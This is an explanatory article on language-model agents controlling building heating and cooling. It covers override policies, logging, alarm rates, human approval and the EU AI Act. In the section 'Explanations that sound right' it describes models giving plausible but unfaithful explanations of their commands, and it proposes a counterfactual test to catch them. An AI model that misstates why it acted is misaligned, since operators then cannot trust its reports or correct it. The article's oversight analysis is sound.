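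A thermostat fixed at 79 °F doesn't fully explain the reports of 88 °F. A working air conditioner of adequate size would have held the lower temperature, so the air conditioners in those homes were either off or too weak, unless the reports were wrong. With the cooling off and 32 °C outside, the example room would take about seven and a half hours to warm from 26 to 31 °C (79 to 88 °F), or under four hours if it had half the heat capacity.

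No language model was involved. Customers had been able to override the system for six years, and Xcel withdrew that option on the kind of afternoon when they most wanted it. Xcel's reason was to relieve the grid, since a blackout would also have stopped the air conditioners. If each lock avoided 1 kW of demand, 22,000 locks would cut demand by 22 MW, but that reduction would disappear if everyone opted out.

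An office that lets an agent respond to a utility's signals may be accepting the same arrangement, so the owner should find out whose command takes priority before signing. The owner could reasonably ask for a temperature at which the lock releases and an exemption for people with medical needs. Tenants should also be told about the lock, because they have to live with the heat even if only the landlord agreed to it.

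### Explanations that sound right

An operator deciding whether to override will probably read the agent's reason first. Neubauer and colleagues list plausible but unfaithful explanations among the recurring failures of language models in this field. An unfaithful explanation doesn't give the considerations that actually produced the command, and a reader without expertise in the plant is unlikely to notice. The fault-diagnosis model fine-tuned by Zhang and co-workers labelled faults almost perfectly but could still explain their cause incorrectly, so a technician who followed the explanation might replace the wrong part.

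This happens because the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text. In the Tokyo loop, the model wrote its reasoning before the commands in the reply, which makes the reasoning more likely to influence them but doesn't guarantee it.

An engineer can test an agent's explanation by changing the fact it mentions. Suppose the agent lowers a heating setpoint "because the calendar shows the room is empty this afternoon". The engineer sends the same request ten times with the original calendar and ten times with one showing a full meeting that afternoon. Repeats are needed because the model's answers vary even when the request stays the same. If the setpoints are the same in both groups, the calendar was not the reason. At the Tokyo study's 3.7 cents a call, the test costs 74 cents. It can show that a stated reason had no effect, but not that the rest of the explanation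 is true.

The agencies suggest that operators ask for AI outputs to come with clear documentation of how the system decided, yet in the same guidance they call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology. A language model will respond to such a request with a fluent explanation, which may not reflect how it decided.

### What the operator needs on the screen

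A record of events is more dependable than a stated reason for them. The review's minimum package includes logs, to which CISA and its partners add timestamps and an identity for the AI that is distinct from any ordinary user or machine. Together with the checks from the previous section, these give roughly the following record for each command.

| Entry | What an operator can find out from it |
|---|---|
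| The full request, with readings, prices and time | Whether the agent had the right data |
| Model version and reply | Whether the model changed before the behaviour did |
| The guard layer's decision | Whether the software clipped or refused the command |
| Value written and value read back | Whether the equipment received it |
| Any override, with name, reason and expiry time | Whether the present state is the agent's work or a person's |

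The agent's separate identity matters for tracing commands. If its software logs in with the operators' shared account, the BMS history won't show whether the agent or an operator issued a command, such as closing a damper.

Such logs can contain personal data. Neubauer and colleagues point out that the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers records of people's presence and their comments about comfort. The Yokohama system used both. Recording votes by zone instead of by name would reduce the privacy problem but would not solve it in a zone with one desk.

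Operators won't read logs all day, so they also need alarms, but alarms can easily become too frequent to be useful. CISA and its partners advise comparing false alarms with the number of real faults. An agent that chooses a new setpoint every 15 minutes for each of 50 zones makes 2,000 decisions in a ten-hour day. If two of them are bad, an alarm that catches 90% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will go off about 22 times a day, and about 20 of those alarms will be false. Most people would soon stop looking. If the alarm wrongly flagged only 0.05% of good decisions, it would go off about three times a day, and nearly two of those alarms would be real.

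The software can wait until a condition has lasted for some time before raising an alarm. A room that is 1 °C outside its temperature band for one reading may have an open door, but if it stays there for half an hour, it probably has a fault. The alarm should give the room, the reading and what the software has already done, such as returning the zone to its schedule, so that the operator knows whether anything is left to do.

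### How much should a person approve?

Having operators approve every command is the most cautious policy, and it takes little time when decisions are infrequent. At half a minute for each set of commands, approving the five daily decisions in Yokohama would take two and a half minutes, and approving the 120 in the Tokyo loop would take an hour. BrainBox's controller makes 1,728 decisions a day, which would take more than 14 hours to approve.

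Approving setpoints can become a habit. Someone who has accepted 500 sensible ones will probably accept the next, and could not tell from the setpoint that the price file was shifted by an hour. Google's data-centre staff found even applying recommendations too much work. Approving a plan for the day may be a better use of an operator's time. An engineer could check "cool to 22 °C from noon, switch off at 16:00, never above 26 °C" against the tariff once, then let the software work within that plan.

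Under supervision by exception, the agent acts within fixed limits and a person is alerted only when something falls outside them, which saves their attention for the cases that need it. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The risk depends on how fast conditions change. A person usually has time to respond to a warming room or stale air, but not to a freezing water coil, which needs automatic protection. Supervision by exception also catches only the faults that someone anticipated.

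The case for giving agents more autonomy is strongest in buildings where nobody can judge their decisions. According to Neubauer and colleagues, most facility-management teams lack the expertise to diagnose faults and optimise operation. In a small school without an engineer, the alternative to an agent may be a schedule that has been wrong since the last refurbishment. Requiring approval from a caretaker who can't judge the agent's requests delays changes without making them safer.

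A building with no skilled staff has nobody to recognise a bad explanation or run the plant by hand, and somebody still has to write and test the agent's limits. A remote engineer could do this for many buildings, but only if alarms are very rare. At three alarms a day per building and five minutes per alarm, 100 buildings would produce 25 hours of work a day. In such buildings, it seems defensible to let an agent adjust comfort setpoints on its own within a narrow range, if each command expires and occupants have a thermostat they can turn, but not to let it control ventilation or boilers on its own, because there is no evidence yet to support that.

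### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance from CISA and its partners is the official text closest to this subject. Nine agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the UK and the US published it on 3 December 2025. It addresses owners of critical infrastructure, but it uses NIST's definition of operational technology, which includes building management systems and fire control systems. The American Hospital Association (2025) told hospitals that the guidance could inform their use of AI in energy control, HVAC and life-safety systems.

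On language models the agencies are blunt. They write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". By safety they mean physical safety, so a comfort setpoint is mostly outside this warning and a smoke damper is inside it. They also advise owners to

- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop;
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control;
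- set thresholds in advance at which the system goes back to non-AI control;
- agree in contracts when the operator can switch AI features off.

Before any of this, an owner should ask whether an established technology would do the job. For many buildings, a well-tuned schedule would.

The agencies expect language models to work mostly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant, and predictive models to work closer to the equipment. They prefer designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI no persistent access to it. An agent that chooses setpoints fits these designs poorly because its replies must enter the control network. Even if the building's software makes only outgoing requests, the replies determine what the equipment does, so the guard layer is still necessary.

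None of this is compulsory. The document states that it imposes no requirements and that all actions under it are voluntary.

### Does the EU AI Act cover heating?

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One category, in Annex III, covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission explains that a failure of these systems could endanger lives and appreciably disrupt social and economic activity.

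A company that pipes hot water to thousands of flats supplies heating in this sense, but an office that heats its own rooms does not, on an ordinary reading. The entry has no size threshold, though, so a landlord whose boiler house serves several blocks is harder to classify.

Even for a heating network, the agent would have to be a safety component. The Commission's example of a safety component is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud-computing centre. This year's amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed the term. Under the amending text, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, service efficiency or convenience don't count.

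An agent that only minimises energy cost therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk duties. But the European Parliament's summary says that products that only optimise performance are exempt if their failure poses no health or safety risk, and a cost-saving agent that could leave a care home unheated in January might not meet that condition. The word "solely" also matters, because an owner who also relies on the agent for frost protection has given it a safety purpose. That is a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to leave frost protection to ordinary controls.

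A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU product laws, such as those on lifts and gas appliances, and needs an independent conformity assessment. An AI system that decided whether a gas burner's flame had gone out could qualify, but one that chose the room temperature would not, provided that the boiler's own protection still worked.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an analysis by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the draft as a narrow gateway to high-risk status for infrastructure.

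Where the Act does classify a system as high-risk, Article 14 contains the clearest legal statement of an override in this field. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. For a heating agent, a safe state means that the schedule is running. Leaving the valves at their last position would not be safe in winter.

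These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of regulated products. McCann FitzGerald says that systems already in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and that public authorities have until August 2030. Replacing the language model behind an agent might count as a significant change. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates the new provisions in Article 6 to August 2028, eight months after the duties begin for stand-alone systems, so a heating network should take legal advice before relying on the optimisation exclusion during that period.

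An ordinary office will probably be outside all of this, which means that the Act will not require its agent to have an override.

### EU rules on building automation

The Energy Performance of Buildings Directive, which the EU revised in 2024, applies to ordinary offices. Member states must require automation and control systems in non-residential buildings whose heating or air conditioning has a rated output above 290 kW, where this is technically and economically feasible. The deadline was the end of 2024, and the threshold drops to 70 kW at the end of 2029. For an office that needs about 100 W of cooling per square metre, these thresholds correspond to floor areas of roughly 2,900 and 700 m².

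The systems must monitor, log and analyse energy use and allow people to adjust it. They must also detect losses of efficiency, inform the person responsible for the building, and communicate with equipment from different manufacturers. Since May 2026 they have also had to monitor indoor environmental quality. Automatic lighting controls with occupancy detection become compulsory for the larger buildings at the end of 2027.

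These requirements make it easier to connect an agent, because they produce the data, logs and common interfaces it needs. They neither require nor forbid AI, and they don't specify whose command takes precedence. The directive also exempts buildings that meet the automation requirement from periodic inspections of their heating and air conditioning, which removes one of the few occasions when an outside engineer might find an override that has been left in place for years.
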